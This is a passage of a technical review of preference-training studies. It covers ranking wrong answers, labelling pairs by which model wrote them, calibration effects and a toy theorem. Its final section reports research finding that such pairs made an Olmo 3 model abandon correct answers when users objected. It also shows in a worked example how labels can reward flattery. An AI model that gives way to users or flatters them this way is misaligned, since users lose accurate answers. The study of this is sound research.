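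On the path problems, right-over-wrong pairs from the model's own answers hardly helped, likely because correct answers were scarce. Llama3-8B solved about one path problem in seven, so ten answers to each of roughly 300 training problems would include only about 430 correct ones, probably concentrated on the easier problems. Adding answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o raised accuracy to 0.268, but with 38 test problems, that is too close to the 0.303 from wrong-over-wrong pairs to show which method is better. The gap between 0.303 and the 0.153 from the model's own right-over-wrong pairs is better evidence that wrong-over-wrong pairs can work better when a model rarely succeeds.

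Yao and colleagues recommend combining right-over-wrong and wrong-over-wrong pairs, partly because one mixture reduced average calibration error the most, by 0.107. That average appears to include a copying mistake, since all three outcomes for this mixture on the path problems are identical to those for wrong-over-wrong pairs alone. Other mixtures still reduced the error by about 0.10, compared with at most 0.06 for right-over-wrong pairs alone. Wrong-over-wrong pairs labelled by order-checked verdicts also reduced it by 0.10 on their own on these three tasks, so the wrong-over-wrong pairs may account for the mixtures' better calibration.

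### More accurate labels, similar models

One would expect the oracle labels to produce the best models, since their accuracy is 1 by definition. The next table shows the changes averaged over the four tasks and both pools of answers. The other label accuracies come from the ranking tests.

| Source of labels | Label accuracy | Score of remaining errors | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
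| Order-checked verdicts | 0.624 | +0.064 | +0.039 | −0.071 |
| Scores, widest 50% of gaps | 0.641 | +0.062 | +0.033 | −0.032 |
| Scores, widest 10% of gaps | 0.709 | +0.087 | +0.065 | −0.017 |
| Oracle | 1 | +0.084 | +0.045 | −0.056 |

Labels from scores with the strict filter improved accuracy more than the oracle's labels did, although about three in ten of the filtered labels were wrong. Across all the results, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.260 between label accuracy and the improvement in the remaining errors. The correlations with improvements in accuracy (0.002) and calibration (−0.013) were close to zero. Better labels were clearly associated with better models only on the biographies.

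They conclude from this that the method is not sensitive to label accuracy, but their data can't support so general a claim. With test sets this small, even a real benefit of a few points could go unnoticed. The filtered pairs may also have had wider quality gaps, which could make up for their less accurate labels. The strict filter keeps only pairs that GPT-4o scored far apart, while the oracle seems to have had no such filter, so it would label even a pair of biographies with 60% and 61% of their claims supported.

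Some of the gain may have nothing to do with the ranking. Practice on the task's format, or a general shift away from the model's usual mistakes, might help regardless of which answer is labelled better. Yao and colleagues did not train on random or reversed labels, which they would have needed to do to rule this out.

### Reversing the labels

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, did train on reversed labels, though with a different model and on maths problems. They sampled solutions to 3,500 problems from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, and built four sets of pairs from them. The first set paired a correct chosen solution with an incorrect rejected one, and the second reversed those labels. In the third set both solutions were correct, and in the fourth both were incorrect. They trained the larger Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO. Nemotron-4B wrote both solutions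 in every pair, whereas in the paper's other experiments the chosen solutions came from a stronger model than the rejected ones.

Before this training, the model averaged about 71.1% over seven maths benchmarks. After it, all four versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct-over-incorrect pairs gave the highest score and incorrect-over-incorrect pairs the lowest. Even the reversed pairs, which reward incorrect solutions over correct ones, improved the model slightly.

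Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from whether the final answer is correct. The results from the reversed pairs don't fit this explanation very well. Correct solutions should contain better reasoning on average, so a model that learned from reasoning quality should have got worse when trained on the reversed pairs.

The DPO gradient makes the result even more puzzling. When training starts, every pair has the same weight, so swapping the chosen and rejected answers exactly reverses the gradient. If a small step on the correct-over-incorrect pairs raises accuracy, a small step on the reversed pairs should lower it. This symmetry breaks down as training goes on, and both versions could then move probability from the sampled solutions to better ones. But Lee and colleagues used a very low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁸, which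 probably kept the model close to its starting point.

Chance and the choice of checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) could explain much of the pattern. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from shortly before the loss levelled off. If they judged performance on the same benchmarks, each trained model's score was the best of several, while the untrained model had only one. They report no repeated runs or error bars for this test. Two of the seven benchmarks have only 30 problems each. By a rough calculation from the usual sizes of all seven, the standard error of a difference between two averages is up to one point. Training on the incorrect-over-incorrect pairs gained only 0.8 points, and the best and worst versions differed by only 1.1.

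The scores on science and other technical questions varied even less. They were 57.26% for correct-over-incorrect pairs, 57.09% for incorrect-over-incorrect, 56.72% for correct-over-correct and 56.63% for reversed pairs. The two versions with incorrect rejected solutions scored about half a point higher on average, and Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO may teach more by pushing the model away from flawed reasoning than by pulling it towards good solutions. That would be encouraging for anyone with only wrong answers to train on, but such a small difference is only limited evidence for it.

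Two details of the design also limit what we can learn from the experiment about scarce correct answers. Lee and colleagues give no rule for deciding which of two incorrect solutions to mark as chosen. If the choice was arbitrary, these pairs differ from Yao and colleagues' wrong-over-wrong pairs, in which a judge picked the less wrong answer. And a problem can supply all four kinds of pair only if the model sometimes solves it, so none of the pairs came from problems the model never solves.

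Correctness sometimes matters a lot. On the crosswords, Llama3-8B scored 18 points higher with right-over-wrong pairs than it did in its best result with wrong-over-wrong pairs. Llama3-8B still had a lot of room to improve on those puzzles, whereas Nemotron-8B solved 91% of one standard set of competition problems before this training, and no set of pairs changed its average by as much as 2 points.

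### Confidence and calibration

Yao and colleagues expected wrong-over-wrong pairs to improve calibration because the pairs make a model distinguish between degrees of error. Calibration error fell by 0.044 on average, mostly because of the results on the path problems, but the fall has more than one cause. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the error falls when the model gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same.

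Two of the path results show the difference, assuming that both models were overconfident throughout. With the strictly filtered scores and all three models' answers, accuracy rose by 0.161 and calibration error fell by 0.127, so average confidence must have risen from about 0.79 to 0.83. With order-checked verdicts on the model's own answers, accuracy rose by only 0.037 but calibration error fell by 0.156, so average confidence must have dropped to about 0.67, which means that only this second model became more cautious. Yao and colleagues suspect that filtering for wide gaps removes the close comparisons from which a model could learn caution.

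Their measure of confidence is also weak. It is based on the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and the values they report for whole worked solutions look like per-token averages. A model can assign high probabilities to the wording of a solution while being uncertain about the result.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured confidence more directly in *Know When You're Wrong* and found less favourable results for DPO. On multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. On open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks using SFT, reinforcement learning or DPO.

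| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

AUROC is the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly picked correct answer than in a randomly picked incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DPO made AUROC worse, although it lowered the calibration error. Confidence also stayed near 0 or 1 for most answers. On one set of yes/no questions, a tenth of the answers had an average confidence of 1.000, but only 76% of them were correct.

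Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the error also fell on both versions of TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, where accuracy dropped slightly. Most of the fall in average AUROC came from GSM8K, where it went from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks hardly changed.

In this experiment, every chosen answer was correct or matched the answer key. For multiple-choice questions and questions about whether an answer was correct, Xie and colleagues rejected a wrong option picked at random. For maths and quiz questions, they rejected an empty answer. These rejected answers were quite unlike those in wrong-over-wrong pairs. A model can learn to prefer a full solution to a blank without learning anything about how solutions go wrong, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that ranking wrong answers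 improves calibration.

However, their explanation of DPO's overconfidence would also apply to wrong-over-wrong pairs. SFT trains a model to match how often each answer appears in its data, which tends to keep its probabilities realistic. DPO only rewards a wider margin between two answers, so it can keep pushing the model towards certainty. Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning to restore calibration, which may well help after DPO too. But their SFT data consisted of correct labels and the model's own solutions that matched the answer key, which a developer training on wrong answers lacks.

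## Pairing a weak model's answers with a weaker model's

Ranking wrong answers takes a capable judge, and on hard problems even a capable judge is often mistaken. It is easier to label answers by which model wrote them. If one model is generally better than another, a developer can have both answer every prompt, then mark the better model's answer as chosen and the other's as rejected without comparing them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such pairs can improve a model that is already as good as the better of the two models.

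Geng and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models. They removed every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They then trained two Llama models, both stronger than any model left in the data. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks before this training. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 57.8 and scored 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

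### The hypothesis

Geng and colleagues write μ(x, y) for the quality of answer y to prompt x, and call the difference in quality between two answers the delta. Their hypothesis is that there are naturally occurring pairs, with μ(x, y_c) > μ(x, y_r), that meet two conditions:

- Low absolute quality: the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it does harm or at best doesn't help.
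- Extrapolated gain: preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen answer.

Intuitively, SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, so a weak answer makes a stronger model worse. Training on a preference pair instead moves the model in the direction from the worse answer to the better one, and the model can keep improving past the quality of the chosen answer.

The hypothesis claims only that such pairs exist, so a dataset that makes the model worse doesn't refute it. A developer still has to find out which pairs work.

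### Two controlled tests

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9. They trained it on about 16,000 examples with fixed numbers of sections.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
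| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

The model wrote more than three sections before training, and SFT on three-section answers lowered its count. Training it to prefer three-section answers to two-section ones raised the count to 81.1. Reversing the labels lowered the count, and pairs with equal numbers of sections barely changed it, so the gain came from the difference between the answers.

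The result also shows a danger of extrapolation. In one example from Geng and colleagues, the trained model bolds almost every word, which makes the answer unreadable. A pair in which the chosen answer has three sections and the rejected answer has two doesn't indicate how many sections would be too many.

In their other test, Geng and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts. The larger model was then trained with DPO to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

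A gain of 0.4 points could be luck, but reversing the labels is a useful check. The direction of the labels mattered in both of these tests, unlike in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where even reversed pairs slightly improved the model.

### Replacing GPT-4o and the large models

The full-scale test started from the published recipe for Tülu 3. Its developers built their preference data from 271,000 prompts. A pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answered each prompt, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

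Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced all the answers. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. They used no judge or answer key. This produced 264,806 pairs with no duplicate prompts, using about 6% of the computation that the original answers required.

| Training pairs | Chosen model's own average | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after training |
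|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

On average across 11 benchmarks, the best dataset built from weak models' answers matched the original Tülu 3 dataset, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower (an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44). Its 0.4-point lead on the benchmarks means little, because Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and dataset sizes, then kept the best of five random seeds. (Tülu 3's developers also pick the best of several seeds.) The gain of 6.2 points over the starting model is much too large to be explained by this selection. More than a third of it comes from AlpacaEval 2, but the other ten benchmarks still rose by over 4 points on average.

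However, Qwen 2.5 3B is weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT only on average. It scores higher on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and on MATH it scores 63.1 against Tülu's 31.2. Training raised Tülu's MATH score to 42.6, but that gain may have come from learning from a model that was already better at math.

The clearest evidence for the hypothesis comes from tasks on which the model that wrote the chosen answers does worse than Tülu, the model being trained. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 64.0, yet its answers helped raise Tülu's score from 71.3 to 78.6. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solves 66.2% of GSM8K's word problems, and training Tülu to prefer its answers to the 0.5B model's raised Tülu's accuracy from 76.0% to 79.8%.

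The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own developers' judged data. Tülu's average still rose to 62.4 when DPO was replaced with SimPO, the loss that made Yao and colleagues' model collapse.

### Model size as a label

Labelling pairs by model size assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and it chose the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size labels. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, which penalises long answers. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, probably because GPT-4o tends to choose longer answers.

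In one pair, the question is how many cupcakes are left from two and a half dozen if everyone in a class takes one. The class has 27 pupils, a teacher and an aide, and three pupils are absent. The 3B model counts 26 people and correctly answers 30 − 26 = 4. The 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers 30 − 24 = 6. In other pairs, the larger model gives more detail, or explains an answer that the smaller one only states.

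Some of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers has little to do with reasoning. The rejected answers were longer, averaging 777 tokens against 709 for the chosen ones. When the 1.5B model wrote the chosen answers and the 0.5B model wrote the rejected ones, the rejected answers averaged 1,318 tokens and the chosen ones 777. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A pair with such an answer is labelled correctly, but training on it mainly teaches the model not to repeat itself.

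Labels based on model size are noisier on maths problems than on search questions. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked these labels against answer keys for seven pairs of models. This was possible only for questions that exactly one model in the pair got right, about a fifth of the total. The larger model was the correct one in 66 to 67% of these cases on GSM8K maths problems, and in 84 to 89% on questions that require several web-style searches of Wikipedia.

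Two thirds is not much better than a coin toss, and no one knows how good the labels are on the remaining questions, where Sun and colleagues report that both answers were usually wrong. That is odd for GSM8K, since the larger models in these pairs solve between 74% and 84% of its test problems. The exact-match check may have rejected correct results in an unexpected format.

### Where the gains stop

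Geng and colleagues also varied the quality gap. The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. For each pair, they built a dataset of 100,000 prompts and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it. To measure the gaps, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model from 1 to 5.

The trained model's average rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, even though its developers built it quite differently. Both that dataset and the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B have gaps above that level, which helps explain why they performed alike.

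Better chosen answers helped DPO until the model writing them was about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, after which further improvement added little. Pairs with the 1.5B model's answers as chosen helped less than the gap between chosen and rejected would predict, probably because that model is so much weaker than Tülu. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen, possibly because Tülu's SFT stage had already used answers from strong models.

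Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both used the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones. The rejected answers came from the 32B model in one dataset and the 14B model in the other. The chosen and rejected answers both lost probability during training, as sometimes happens in DPO. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good answers less likely.

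### A theorem about two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in a much simpler setting, a classifier that gives yes-or-no labels. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, or a point in d dimensions. A flat boundary through the origin divides the points labelled yes from those labelled no, and an arrow θ* at right angles to the boundary points to the yes side. The student θ₀, the better teacher θ_c and the worse teacher θ_r are arrows too, each with its own boundary. A model makes a mistake only when x falls between its boundary and the true one, so

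$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle between the model's arrow and } \theta^*}{180^\circ}$$

A student at 36° from θ* is therefore 80% accurate, and teachers at 54° and 72° are 70% and 60% accurate.

Training makes the better teacher's label more likely and the worse teacher's label less likely. Where the teachers agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, each step moves the student along v = θ_c − θ_r, with both arrows scaled to length one. Part of v points along θ*, because the better teacher is closer to the truth. The rest points sideways, at right angles to θ*, and comes from the teachers' errors. The student improves at first if

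$$\kappa = \underbrace{(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful signal}} - \underbrace{\alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle}_{\text{noise}} > 0$$

Here each α is the cosine of the angle between a model and θ*. The vectors e₀ and e_v are the components of the student and of v perpendicular to θ*. Their inner product ⟨e₀, e_v⟩ is positive when they point in similar directions, so the noise does harm when the teachers' errors add to the student's own.

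The student above has a cosine of 0.809, and the teachers have cosines of 0.588 and 0.309. The useful signal is (0.588 − 0.309) × (1 − 0.809²) ≈ 0.096. It depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is, so it is positive even though both are worse than the student. It shrinks as the student's cosine approaches 1.

The noise is small in a space with many dimensions because two random directions there are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their inner product is close to zero. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the typical size of the noise in this example is about 0.59/√(d − 1). That is 0.20 in ten dimensions, twice the signal, but only 0.013 in 2,000. Geng and colleagues prove that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Their bound is conservative, and by a rough calculation fewer than 100 dimensions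 would be enough.

The student's training also has to stop in time. If it continues indefinitely, the student's arrow ends up pointing along v, and its accuracy falls to about 57%. Even with no noise and the best stopping point, accuracy reaches only about 80.2%. The theorem shows that improvement is possible, but the mechanism it describes yields far less than the 6 points Tülu gained.

It also doesn't explain why DPO succeeds where SFT fails. In this example, briefly imitating the 70% teacher alone would also help, with a signal of 0.588 × (1 − 0.809²) ≈ 0.20, twice that of the pair. Pairs have a clearer advantage when both teachers make the same mistakes as the student, because imitation would reinforce those mistakes, while subtracting one teacher from the other cancels them. Language models learn from much the same text, so they probably share many errors, but the 90% result assumes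 the errors are unrelated.

The theorem covers a linear classifier that outputs single labels, which is very different from a language model that produces long answers. Its loss also leaves out DPO's reference model and the weight that shrinks as the margin grows. Under the theorem, a wider gap between the teachers always means a larger expected gain, but in Geng and colleagues' experiments the gains levelled off.

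### Reasoning models

Lee and colleagues tested the recipe on long mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B, which solves 61% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard school competition. The chosen solutions came from s1-7B, which solves 18.5%, and the rejected ones from s1-3B, which solves 4.8%. For comparison, they also built pairs from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, using a checker to match correct solutions with incorrect ones.

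DPO improved Nemotron-8B by a similar amount with either dataset, whereas SFT improved it on DeepSeek-R1's solutions but made it worse on s1-7B's. These results match the hypothesis and are encouraging for developers without an answer key. But Nemotron-8B again had little room to improve on the easier maths benchmarks.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and replaced the chosen one with stronger models, up to Nemotron-49B. Maths scores barely changed. Scores on science questions and programming rose steadily, although all the training problems were mathematical. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated the reasoning in each solution from 1 to 5. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions in how well each step follows from the last grew from 0.96 with s1-7B as the chosen model to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

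They attribute the gains outside maths to the wider gap. But the rejected model never changed, so the chosen solutions also got better whenever the gap widened. Nemotron-49B scores 77.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, compared with Nemotron-8B's 57.7%. The model may have been learning from a stronger teacher rather than from the contrast between chosen and rejected solutions.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of pairs built from GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The DeepSeek-R1 models in the table are small models trained to imitate the full-size R1. Each score is an average over four maths and knowledge benchmarks.

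| Training pairs | Chosen model's own average | Lead over rejected model | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 58.7 | 11.4 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 62.7 | 9.3 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B | 67.2 | 11.9 | 77.2 |

All three chosen models are weaker than Qwen3-8B, but all three sets of pairs improved it. The gains were larger when the chosen model's own score was higher. A wider gap between the chosen and rejected models didn't always bring a larger gain, as the Llama pair has a wider gap than the Qwen3 pair but helped less. Three pairs from different families are too few to show whether the gap or the quality of the chosen answer matters more, but a developer shouldn't choose a pair by its gap alone.

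Sun and colleagues found one pair of models that seemed to do harm on search questions. They trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers from the 7B ZeroSearch model, which had learned with a simulated search engine, over answers from the 3B version. Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, fell by 1.3 points. They suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had trained on simulated searches of different difficulty and so learned different skills. The drop may also be chance, because MuSiQue scores varied by about 3 points between random seeds in another of their experiments.

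### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes using this approach to train the family's reasoning version. Its developers had already trained the model by SFT, and more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made it worse. The same reasoning helped when they used it as the chosen answers and paired it with much worse rejected ones. They made the rejected answers as bad as possible to widen the gap in quality between the two, and called the resulting dataset Dolci Think DPO.

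*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rejected answers came from Qwen3-0.6B. It also finds that pairs like these can make a model more likely to agree with its user. Prignano and colleagues' pairs came from the same two models.

Olmo 3 did not need a judge for these pairs, but it did need a strong model, Qwen3-32B, to write the chosen answers. The results support the claim that a model can still learn from the contrast between two answers when it no longer learns from imitation. They are weaker evidence that poor chosen answers are good enough, since Qwen3-32B is a capable reasoner.

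### A less favourable test

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) challenge the recipe most directly in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but took all the chosen answers from one larger model and all the rejected answers from one smaller model. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on five datasets built from single model pairs changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with a mean change of −0.14.

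The results were similar for six other models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The judged data improved all six, by 0.52 to 3.83 points. Pairs that chose Qwen3-4B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's improved three models and made three worse, with changes from +1.64 to −2.99 points.

Curci and colleagues blame differences in style. If the same model writes every chosen answer, its habits reveal the label, and the model in training can learn those habits instead of better reasoning. Suppose the larger model uses some feature f, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its answers, and the smaller model uses it in a share p_r. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, and tosses a coin when it doesn't distinguish the answers, will be right with probability

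$$\text{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

If a stylistic habit appears in 90% of the weak model's answers and 30% of the weaker model's, guessing from that habit alone whether an answer was chosen or rejected is right 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because their habits stay the same. If a judge instead chooses between answers from a pool of models, answers in any given style are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so style predicts the outcome less reliably.

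Length and formatting were sometimes strong clues to which answer was the chosen one. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected GSM8K answers using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists. Its AUROC was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00, a perfect separation, for another.

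During training, the policy also ranked single-pair data correctly far more often than judged data, without doing better on the benchmarks. This is consistent with the policy using style as a shortcut, but it would also happen if the single pairs were simply easier to tell apart. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so they have not shown that style caused the poor results.

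These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger version of OLMo2-1B-SFT. One difference is the strength of the models that wrote the answers. In one of Curci and colleagues' datasets, Gemma 2 27B wrote the chosen answers and Gemma 2 9B the rejected ones. The 9B model solves 79.5% of GSM8K and OLMo2-1B-SFT only 51.9%, so even the rejected answers were often better than OLMo2-1B-SFT's own. This dataset resembles the two Qwen 2.5 datasets that made Tülu worse. The difference in strength can't explain every failure, because pairs with Qwen3-4B's answers chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's also did little for OLMo2-1B-SFT.

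The two groups also chose their settings differently. Curci and colleagues selected the learning rate and β on separate benchmarks, which guards against lucky results, but they don't report trying several seeds. They found training on single-pair data unusually sensitive to the learning rate. At 10⁻⁶ the model often got much worse, and sometimes scored lower than before DPO, so they also tried rates as low as 10⁻⁸. A developer who reuses settings from judged data could easily conclude that the pairs are useless.

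Using more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, then drew each pair's chosen and rejected answers from different tiers, still without a judge. Compared with using the average single pair of models, this increased the gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B. It also helped Qwen1.5-4B slightly, but not Mistral-7B. Training on judged data produced larger gains for all four models, including 3.83 points for Gemma and 3.18 for Qwen2. The tier method requires benchmarks that rank the nine models correctly on the target task, and such benchmarks may not exist for a task with no answer key.

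Mixing data from different models can work less well than using one good pair. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three of their reasoning datasets together, it scored 74.9, about the same as the average of the three separate runs and well below the 77.2 from the DeepSeek-R1 pair alone. They got 79.3 by training separate low-rank weights on each dataset and then merging them.

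## Unwanted traits passed on by the choice of models

A model can pick up more than formatting habits from a fixed pair of source models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues found that DPO made an Olmo 3 model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected to it, even though almost none of the training data showed a model doing this. The cause appears to be the choice of models that wrote the answers.

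### What the labels reward

Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R writes every rejected one. Someone sees two answers to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, without their labels. Either C wrote y₁ and R wrote y₂, or the reverse, and both are equally likely in advance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y₁ is the chosen answer is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

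where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each model gives to an answer. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the log-ratio ln(p_C/p_R) as the reward. As Blank and colleagues point out, this log-ratio is therefore the reward that best explains the labels. The policy that DPO aims for is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

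With β = 0.1, if C is twice as likely as R to write an answer, that answer's probability is multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. In practice, training moves towards this policy but stops long before reaching it.

The reward favours any trait that is more common in C's answers than in R's, whether or not it makes an answer better. Suppose C answers correctly 80% of the time and R 60%, while C opens with a compliment in 30% of its answers and R in 10%. If the two features are independent, the reward for a correct answer is ln(0.8/0.6) − ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.98 higher than for an incorrect one. The reward for an answer with a compliment is ln(0.3/0.1) − ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 1.35 higher than for one without. The labels in this example therefore reward flattery more strongly than correctness, although nobody intended them to reward flattery.

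This derivation covers only the prompts in the training data. We need an experiment to find out whether a model will carry a trait over to quite different conversations.

### Giving way to an objection

Blank and colleagues used a two-turn test in which a model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the user then challenges the answer. They wrote 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of conversations in which the model switches from the correct option to a wrong one, averaged over the challenges. All 49 models in the study initially answered each of the 1,000 questions correctly, so the questions were fairly easy.

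The Olmo 3 chat model with 7 billion parameters gave way to challenges to its answers an average of 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after subsequent reinforcement learning. After DPO, the rate was 0% for one challenge and 92% for another. The SFT model already gave way 97.5% of the time to six other challenges that named a specific wrong option as correct. DPO therefore extended an existing weakness to vaguer objections. The model had to reply with a single letter and could not defend its answer, so the rates may differ in ordinary conversation.

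About half of this model's DPO data came from Qwen3-32B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected). For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on each half separately:

| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO, judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO, full dataset | 31.6% |
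| DPO, two-model pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO, two-model pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

The rate for the two-model pairs is given as 35% in the paper's text and 38.1% in its full results. The reversal is strong evidence that the direction of the labels matters, but it is not a remedy, because the model trained on reversed labels scored only 39.3% on MMLU, compared with 57.7% for the original labels. Part of that loss came from long-winded answers that hit the length limit before naming an option.

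A second experiment kept the prompts fixed. Training on the original judge-labelled DPO data for Tülu 3 lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

The Olmo model trained on two-model pairs also became far more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B, whose sycophancy rate was 13.6%. Geng and colleagues' model similarly learned to write far more bold sections than its chosen answers contained. Weak data is useful because models extrapolate past the chosen answers, but they evidently extrapolate unwanted traits too.

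SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the contrast with the rejected answers. Six other losses that use both good and bad answers, including SimPO and two anchored variants of DPO, gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%. The highest rate is less reliable because almost half of that model's second replies contained no readable option.

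### Can the source models' own rates predict the result?

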